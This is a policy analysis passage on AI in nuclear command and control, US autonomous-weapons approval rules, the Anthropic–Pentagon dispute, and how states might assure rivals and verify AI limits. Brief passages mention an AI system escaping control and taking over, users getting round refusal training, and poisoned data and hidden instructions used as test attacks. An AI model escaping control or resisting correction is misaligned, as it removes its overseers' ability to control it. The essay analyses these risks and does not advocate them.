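Allies and private companies could also undermine limits on cyberattacks and submarine tracking. Su and colleagues suggest that American allies such as Japan, if they doubted American protection, might seek their own means of disrupting an enemy's nuclear command. A US–China pledge would not bind them, and China might suspect that Washington had asked them to do what Washington had promised not to do. Jiang worries that Elon Musk, who controls Starlink, can decide for personal or commercial reasons whether to provide its services in a war.

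A third party could also break into a nuclear network to start a war between two states. If the United States and China had agreed not to enter each other's networks, each would be quicker to blame the other for an intrusion, because the innocent explanation, routine spying, would be less likely. The two governments could reduce this danger by promising not to help anyone else carry out such an attack and by agreeing in advance to share technical evidence about any intrusion they deny.

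Jiang suggests that China and the United States use their separate relationships to bring in other nuclear states, with China talking to Pakistan and the United States to India. This is more realistic than waiting for a treaty among all nine nuclear states. It would matter most in South Asia, where a government that found an intruder in its command network during a crisis might have only minutes to decide who was responsible.

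## How a state would enforce limits on its own forces and suppliers

A government that promised to keep AI out of some nuclear tasks, or away from a rival's submarines, would have to make its own officers, engineers and suppliers comply. It could do this by refusing to approve, certify or buy systems that would break the promise. The United States has published more about how it approves military AI than other nuclear powers have. Its rules are mostly meant to stop weapons from attacking the wrong target, so they only partly address the causes of a pre-emptive strike.

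### Approving autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it again before fielding.

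Before development, the officials check that the design allows the human judgment the directive requires, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test results, adequate training for operators, a way to monitor the weapon in service and a full legal review.

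None of this is a ban. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" does not require a human in the loop. A person can assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

The directive would not clearly require senior review for any of the five hypothetical systems compared earlier.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
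| Automatic nuclear launcher | Arguably not | People chose its targets in advance |
| Model that estimates the chance of imminent attack | No | It is not a weapon |
| Submarine-tracking software | No | It is not a weapon |
| Cyber agent | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Self-firing missile interceptor | Not if it defends a ship or base and an operator can stop it | The directive exempts supervised local defence |

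The launcher may fall outside the directive's limits on autonomous weapons because the directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selected its targets, even if the weapon itself determines when to fire. Other American policy would still forbid such a launcher, since the government has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Rules for weapon systems could then cover software for hunting mobile launchers, but they would still not cover a model that only forecasts an attack.

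The checks also don't cover how a rival might react, so an armed drone that hunted missile submarines could pass them all. To keep a promise about a rival's second-strike capability, the Pentagon would have to add a check on how a weapon affects that capability and give someone the authority to reject a weapon on those grounds.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Officials are most likely to ask for a waiver during a crisis, when a new weapon is also most likely to alarm a rival. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

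Some limits exist only as orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that can find and track targets by itself, although an operator reportedly still decides whether it attacks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons forbids commanders to use a weapon more autonomously than its approval allows, but the hardware may not prevent this.

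The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update might radically change the American approach. A revised targeting doctrine from April gives some idea of the direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop instead of in it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

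The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would write the review process into law, so a defence secretary could not change it without Congress. Operators would have to be able to stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which is firmer than section 1638's statement of policy. But it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, and the House committee's version is much sparser.

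Other nuclear powers disclose less. Britain, France, Russia and China belong to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires members to review whether new weapons are lawful, but not to publish the results. Britain and France say the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons.

### Testing and updates

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees such tests to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warns that if the staff shortage continues, the office will struggle to oversee tests of whether weapons work as they should.

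In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The team that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a military would rely on monitoring to discover that a warning model had begun to make mistakes.

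Hegseth is also making some approvals faster. In a September memo on defences against drones, he asked for legal reviews within 10 days and required a signed explanation for every rejected request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later he ordered preparations for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the plan includes a new way of buying systems, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding. Speed makes sense when drones are already flying over a base, but a rule that makes refusal harder than approval would be a mistake for a system that tracks missile submarines.

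Software updates can also require a new approval. The directive requires another senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. For smaller changes, engineers only have to show that the update has not weakened critical safety features. "Substantially" is the kind of word that the chair of the Geneva talks rejected as ambiguous, and the office that wants the update has a motive to read it narrowly to avoid another senior review.

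An instruction that took effect in September 2026 adds some protection. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that developers must record which models and datasets they used. These records would help investigators trace a fault. But retraining a model can change its behaviour without changing any code that a reviewer could read. The directive also requires weapons to be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct faults, but this also makes limits just as quick to remove.

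### Certification for nuclear use

Equipment that handles or launches nuclear weapons has to meet stricter standards. The US Air Force certifies it before use, and independent analysts search critical software for errors that could cause an accidental or unauthorised launch. American standards dating from 1968 require that a weapon caught in an accident such as a fire have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion.

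Engineers can meet such a standard with physical safety devices whose failures they understand. With a machine-learning model they would have to rely much more on testing. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in a million, testers would need

*n* ≈ 3/*p* = 3,000,000

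tests without a single failure. The tests would also have to resemble a real nuclear crisis, for which there is almost no data. Language models are especially hard to test. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, point out that human testers cannot question a large model for long enough to discover everything it can do.

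A strict certifier would therefore probably keep such models away from launch controls. But this kind of certification guards against accidental and unauthorised launches, and does not cover a launch that a president authorises after being misled by a warning model.

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes American officers who want AI for tasks including warning and advice. General Cotton wanted to use AI to give a president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted it to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot cybersecurity trends. All of them wanted human oversight.

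Neuman's remarks show how hard that oversight could be. He wanted a person in the loop to verify the transmitted data, because nobody could trust the output if the data was corrupt. But he wanted AI to choose the path, because no human operator could tell which of a hundred signals an enemy had compromised. The person's check would be useful only with a separate source of information, such as a second copy of the order sent over another link.

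The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a common method for assessing AI in American NC3 and in the care of the warhead stockpile. Testers would look for three kinds of problem:

- *Confabulation*, in which a model confidently presents false content. Testers would measure how often this happens under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data like the data the model would receive in service, some of it secret.
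- *Poor interaction between people and AI*, including automation bias. Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure.
- *Weak information security*. Testers would attack the system with known methods, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions, and watch how both the model and its operators responded.

Scrutiny would be stricter where a failure could lead to escalation, so an early-warning model would face more of it than a model of how warheads age. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that looks after the warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write the method. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons, either as members or through a subcommittee.

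The test of tired operators is the best part of the proposal, because it measures whether people would catch an error. But the proposal sets no pass mark and gives nobody a veto, and Strategic Command would help judge systems it wants to use. The proposal lists damage to second-strike capability among the dangers of AI, but none of the three tests would measure it. A better version would let an office outside Strategic Command block a system and specify in advance how many false warnings operators have to reject.

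### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can set limits too. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and early in 2026 it refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but said today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use such AI in autonomous weapons, so the dispute was mainly about future use.

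On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology.

Two courts have since reached different results under different legal provisions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the designation illegal, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply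 Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude would refuse tasks the contract allowed, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not stop the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

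The Pentagon's case rests on accountability and speed. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a commander cannot renegotiate a contract during an attack. If a missile-defence command used a commercial model to assign interceptors to warheads 20 minutes from impact, it could not wait for the supplier to decide whether this counted as a fully autonomous weapon. This time pressure is a good reason to settle such cases before fielding the system, but it does not show that a contract should have no limits.

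Anthropic argues that a maker should be free to refuse uses for which its product is unreliable. The maker knows a good deal about how its model fails, and its refusal does not decide defence policy if the government can buy elsewhere. If Amodei was right about reliability, Claude should also have failed the Pentagon's own tests for such weapons. The maker's refusal is then a second check, useful if testing is weak. But the maker may know little about the military's plans or classified test results, and its judgement can become outdated as models improve.

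Both arguments have merit, and a government can respect both by buying elsewhere when it dislikes a supplier's terms. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that, after delivery, no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This is sensible for a warning system, because a hacker might use the supplier's shutdown mechanism. But it means the supplier has to set its limits before delivery, through the contract and the model's training. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and exceptions can last no more than a year. A company that insists on limits may therefore lose all its national security work.

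A supplier's terms cannot stop a government that has another model to use. NSPM-11 allows agencies to adapt open-source models or build their own. Once a military has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can run the model on its own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A licence might forbid this, but the developer would be unlikely to learn of a breach on a classified network.

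Anthropic's two exclusions were also narrow. They would have let the Pentagon use Claude to forecast an attack, rank strike options or analyse sonar data, as long as a person ordered any strike. In March, after the dispute began, the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

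## Assuring rivals that advanced AI will not be used to overpower them

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a model that the armed forces were already using. To prevent an attack on an unfinished AI project, however, the leading state would have to convince its rival that it will not abuse power it may gain later.

Patell and Guest, of the policy institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examine how the United States could assure rivals that it won't use advanced AI to overpower them. Under the strategy they call restraint, the United States would choose not to threaten the survival of other countries even if its AI made that easy. They argue that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid a preventive war, but don't claim it is the best. Their case depends on how unsure the rival is.

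### How much assurance is enough

Suppose a rival's leaders see a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it will use the advantage against them. They count being overpowered as a loss of 100 and a war now as a loss of 20. If they wait, their expected loss is

0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25,

so they attack. If American assurances cut the chance of hostile use to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to

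0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15,

and they wait. They still don't trust the United States, but they are also unsure that the advantage will ever exist, so partial assurance is enough.

The loss of 20 is for a limited war, such as one confined to attacks on data centres. If the leaders expected nuclear retaliation, they would wait even without an assurance.

In each row of the table, assurance cuts the chance of hostile use by two-fifths, but this fails when the rival is nearly certain of hostile use.

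| What the rival believes | Chance of an advantage | Chance of hostile use, before and after | Expected loss, before and after | Does it still attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of both | 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.3 | 25, then 15 | No |
| Nearly sure of the advantage | 0.95 | 0.5, then 0.3 | 47.5, then 28.5 | Yes |
| Nearly sure of both | 0.95 | 0.95, then 0.57 | 90, then 54 | Yes |

With these losses, the rival waits only if the chance of hostile use is below 0.2 divided by the chance of an advantage. As American AI improves, the rival will grow more confident that the advantage is coming. Once it puts that chance above two-thirds, an assurance that leaves a 30 per cent chance of hostile use will no longer persuade it to wait. The United States would therefore have to become more reassuring as it became more powerful. But Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up, in which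 case it would need to believe in American restraint only until it did.

A promise about intentions also does nothing to prevent accidents. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) notes that if an American system escaped control and took over, China would be no better off than under American domination. Suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance of such a takeover if the system is built, and a 30 per cent chance of hostile use if it stays under control. The rival's expected loss is then 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) × 100 = 22, so it attacks after all.

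### A stronger country and a different president

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a rival might not believe an American promise. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the United States now behaves as a country that others can punish, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if they couldn't. The other is that penalties that matter today could become trivial. A fine of $1 trillion would be about 3 per cent of the present American economy, but only 0.3 per cent of an economy that AI had made ten times larger.

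The other is the type shift problem, which is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. In the example, a rival that sees a 50 per cent chance of an advantage will tolerate up to a 40 per cent chance of hostile use. Imagine that today's president has convinced it completely, but that each election has a 15 per cent chance of producing a president who would use the advantage. The chance of at least one such president in three elections is

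1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39,

which is only just low enough. A fourth election would raise it to 48 per cent.

A large enough penalty could solve the power shift problem. To solve the type shift problem as well, the penalty would have to remain in force after changes of government, even if a new government wanted to abolish it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Anyone can make a promise, so a state may try to support its own with a costly signal, an action whose cost reveals something about the state's intentions or changes its incentives. Scholars of international relations distinguish four kinds, according to when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the state's later actions.

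| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on making AI follow rules |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the payment by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party |

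Sunk costs fail to reassure a rival because an aggressive state would accept them too. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 100 from domination, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. If a gesture with a sunk cost of 10 would persuade the rival to wait, the restrained state would make it to avoid losing 20. The aggressive state would make it too, and would end up 90 ahead after using its advantage, so the gesture does not help the rival tell the two apart.

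A gesture that requires a bigger sacrifice doesn't help. The restrained state would give up at most 20, since beyond that it would lose less by going to war, whereas the aggressive state would give up as much as 120. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state bears them whether or not it keeps its promise.

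Tying hands can work because only a state that breaks its promise suffers the penalty. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 110, even an aggressive United States would not use its advantage. Aggressive and non-aggressive states would both make the promise, so the rival still couldn't tell which it faced, but it could expect either one to keep its word.

A penalty that large is hard to find. The usual penalty is damage to a leader's reputation, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment suggesting that it can make assurances credible. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Foreign governments punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

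Reducible costs are more promising because the state pays in advance. The political scientist Kai Quek gives the example of a government that builds bomb shelters, which cost money at once but make a later war less damaging. The shelters signal a willingness to fight. To signal restraint, a state would instead have to pay money that it would get back only if it did not attack. The payment would still have to exceed the gain from domination, but nobody would have to be willing to punish a superpower afterwards.

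### Making domination impossible

The United States could also try to remove its own option to overpower rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version would build AI systems without dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Another would leave the abilities in but make the systems refuse to use them against other countries, even on the government's orders. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would be completely reassured about American intentions.

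Current methods can't provide either version of the guarantee. Dangerous abilities tend to emerge as AI becomes more capable in general, so engineers would have to find and remove them. Training models to refuse is unreliable because users keep finding ways around it. The rival would also have to be convinced that the United States had no secret system without the guarantee.

Even a perfect guarantee that an AI system would refuse to design weapons might not fully reassure rivals, because the system could still do ordinary research that armed forces later used in weapons. Better batteries, for example, would let underwater drones follow submarines for longer. To rule this out, the United States would have to keep its AI out of a great deal of useful science.

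The guarantee would also have to pass from one generation of AI to the next, since AI systems already help to build their successors. Patell and Guest imagine a system that refuses to help build any successor without the same guarantee. But developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and this scheme would deliberately remove that ability. Someone could also use the same technique to make malicious goals permanent. It would be reckless to accept these risks to prevent a war that may be unlikely.

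*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments. That might help later, but the rival has to decide before such AI exists whether to attack.

### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest outline near-term measures that need no major technical breakthrough. They think each would probably be inadequate alone, but that several together might be enough.

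*Diplomacy.* A government can give private assurances without meaning them, so they prove little. Regular talks can still reveal what American officials consistently care about, and can draw attention to benefits that a rival would share, such as progress against disease. Officials can also use them to renew a promise after a change of government and to get some idea of whether the rival believes it. Public statements can undo this work. Rendall and his co-authors quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which expresses the belief that a frightened rival would expect an aggressive state to hold.

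*Model specifications.* A model specification is a document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave; Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Patell and Guest suggest adding a clause on respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model that followed the clause would refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government. Officials might find the clause easy to get around, but adopting it would still be some evidence of American aims. The government could make the clause harder to remove by requiring audits, a public process for any change, and tight limits on access to models without it.

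The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a bad sign for sovereignty clauses, which are meant to make a model refuse some tasks. The dispute was partly about the fear that Claude would refuse, so a rival would probably expect the armed forces to insist on a version of the model without the clause.

*Institutional checks.* The president could appoint senior officials with a record of caution about using force. The Pentagon could also change its rules for Special Access Programs, which protect its most secret technology. The defense secretary can currently restrict information about some of these programs to a few members of Congress and staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending this practice for weapons derived from AI and promising to use such weapons only in response to aggression. They admit that the reform could alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

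Congress could demand more say before a first strike. Presidents have often used force without its approval, arguing for example that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities". A new law would need careful wording to cover a first strike by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 bill required consultation only before combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders, or delay it. Patell and Guest propose a firm deadline for telling Congress.

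These checks would make a secret or impulsive attack harder, so they would help most against a reckless president acting alone. They would do little to reassure a rival that expected Congress to approve an attack.

### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

The United States could consider more drastic schemes if the danger of war became acute, though Patell and Guest think it very unlikely to accept them today. Under an escrow scheme, it would hand money or other assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Negotiators could in principle make this reducible cost as large as they liked.

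The parties would have to agree on when to return the deposit, since an aggressive state could wait to get its money back and attack the next day. One answer is to deposit something that the United States could keep using. It could house many AI chips in a country over which it had little control and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. However, chips become outdated quickly, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones. A powerful aggressor might also take the deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival.

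Another scheme would use "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the rival would worry about the rest. They would also have to resist deception by either side. The United States might fool its own shield into detecting an attack so that it could strike first, and an enemy might fool the shield into missing a real one. In negotiations, each side would favour criteria for aggression that it secretly knew how to defeat. A rule based on location would be simpler, since a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only need to detect its own position.

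A third party or a machine could also impose penalties automatically, for instance by cutting the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly allowed UN sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But diplomats had time to dispute an accusation against Iran. A switch that acted within minutes could disable American defences because of a false alarm, and an enemy planning an attack would have a strong reason to cause one.

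### Reassurance as a concession

Patell and Guest say restraint is meant to benefit the United States, which would suffer badly in a war with a major power even if it won. Critics may object that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries, but it would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war, and it accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

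The reply is sound if the risk of preventive war is real. In the worked example, though, assurance achieves nothing if the rival would have waited anyway or will attack regardless. Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to think that many leaders would wait anyway. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Measures that require little sacrifice, such as talks, therefore make sense now, while more demanding ones should wait for signs that a rival is seriously considering an attack. By then, however, the rival might use the threat of war to extract further promises. Patell and Guest do not settle how to limit the commitments to reasonable demands such as respect for sovereignty.

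CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* also argues for "restraint", but uses the word to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more investment at home. It holds that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe and that China's pursuit of AI is not an existential threat. A less interventionist United States might frighten its rivals less. But the strategy also favours lighter regulation of American technology companies, which could speed up the AI advances that rivals fear.

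### Not building it, staying level or threatening sabotage

States could agree not to seek a decisive advantage instead of promising not to use one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would neither develop nor deploy superintelligence. Unlike a promise about use, this would make it less likely that a state gains such an advantage or that an AI escapes control. The parties would also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from developing or deploying superintelligence. Unless they defined "reasonable" narrowly, states could use this provision to justify the kind of preventive attack that assurance is meant to avoid.

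The usual objection is that each country would cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing then pays better whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real situation is a trust dilemma, because a race could bring war or loss of control even to the leader. If racing alone scored only 3 and mutual restraint scored 4, a country that gave the other a probability *t* of holding back should also hold back when

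4*t* > 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or *t* > 2/3.

Cooperation would then be possible, but only with considerable trust, so a ban also needs assurance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a series of game models. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in the simplest model, and adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Adding dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI, can create conditions for cooperation.

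A balance of AI capabilities would let both countries continue without either getting far ahead. It would not depend on anyone's intentions. But the leader would have to slow down or help its rival, and a small lead could grow quickly if AI took over AI research. A balance also combines well with assurance. In the worked example, cutting either the chance of an advantage or the chance of hostile use from 50 to 42 per cent leaves an expected loss of 21, and the rival attacks. Cutting both lowers the expected loss to about 18, and the rival waits.

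Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject assurance. They argue that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and that American promises would not reassure Russia, for example. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead rely on the threat of sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they consider practical because large data centres are hard to hide underground and most AI companies have lax security. A state that pressed on despite the threat would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

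Patell and Guest are right that promises alone would not satisfy a rival that was certain it would be overpowered. But they note that they do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust, and a rival that is merely unsure may need only a little. Sabotage has the advantage of working without trust, but in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* Mazarr warns that it could create a hair-trigger balance in which a misjudgement starts a war.

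Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give both countries time to adjust. Since the pledges might not hold, he also wants the United States to keep up in AI and to disperse, conceal and harden its data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favour making the AI industry more resilient over racing or slowing down.

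Hardening data centres makes an attack less attractive, but it can also look like preparation for domination. Suppose it raises the rival's loss from attacking from 20 to 30, but also raises the rival's estimate of the chance of hostile use from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, which is more than 30, so the rival attacks. If assurances had already lowered the estimate to 30 per cent, the same 20-point rise would bring it to only 50 per cent. The expected loss from waiting would be 25, and the rival would wait. The United States would therefore be safer if it offered assurances before hardening its data centres.

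## Verifying that limits are being kept

Assurances work better if a rival can check them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence that another party is keeping a commitment. Satellites supplied much of this evidence for the nuclear treaties of the 1970s because missile silos are large and do not move. Limits on AI often concern software, which satellites cannot photograph.

### Why software is hard to inspect

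The same armed drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and the only difference may be its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, accepts that an inspector could in principle read the code. But armed forces would find this far too intrusive, and they could upload a different version soon after the inspector left. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research to change that.

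A model that interprets warnings or ranks strike options is even harder to find, because it is not attached to a weapon. It may run on an ordinary server that did some other job the week before. An inspector who found the server could learn what it was running that day, but not what it would run in a crisis.

Many of the proposed limits also require a state to prove that it lacks something, such as an automatic launcher. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. An inspector who finds no automatic launcher at 200 command posts still doesn't know whether there is one at the 201st. Inspectors usually ask a state to declare its sites and equipment, which gives them specific claims to test, and then look for anything missing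 from the declaration. They can also count an input that exists in limited quantities, such as uranium or AI chips, because a chip they have accounted for cannot be in secret use elsewhere. But counting chips would not reveal a small warning model, because it needs very few of them.

Inspections would be most dangerous in the nuclear command, control and communications network (NC3). To confirm that no AI model sits between the sensors and the president, inspectors would have to trace every link that carries warning data. Their findings could also help an enemy plan a first strike, because cutting those links could delay retaliation. An inspection meant to reassure a rival could therefore make striking first look less risky to that rival.

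### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a model of this problem. One state could arm in secret, and another wants to stop it. Each attempt to cheat costs *k* and has a chance *λ* of succeeding at once. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. Compared with what the cheater would have if the deal collapsed, success is worth *G* and keeping the deal is worth *S*. Leaving out the model's discounting of future gains, the state has no reason to cheat if

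[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, multiplied by what the deal is worth. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose a deal is worth 10, the prize is worth 50 and the cost is 1. For something slow to build, such as a battleship, *λ* might be 0.1. The right side is then 4, and the state complies if it has at least a one-in-three chance of being caught. If the state can cheat by changing software, *λ* might be 0.5. The right side is then 24, while the left side cannot exceed 10 even with perfect detection. This stretches the model, which Coe and Vaynman designed for arming that takes many attempts, but it shows that the speed of a breach matters as much as its visibility, because detection does little good once the cheating has succeeded.

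Inspections raise *τ*, but the inspecting side may also learn from them how to win a war. A deal therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to attack. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

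In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding his weapons programmes. The same office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to these kinds of sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

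Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see battleships, which took years to build. They did not agree to limit armies and air forces. Britain refused the necessary inspections because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

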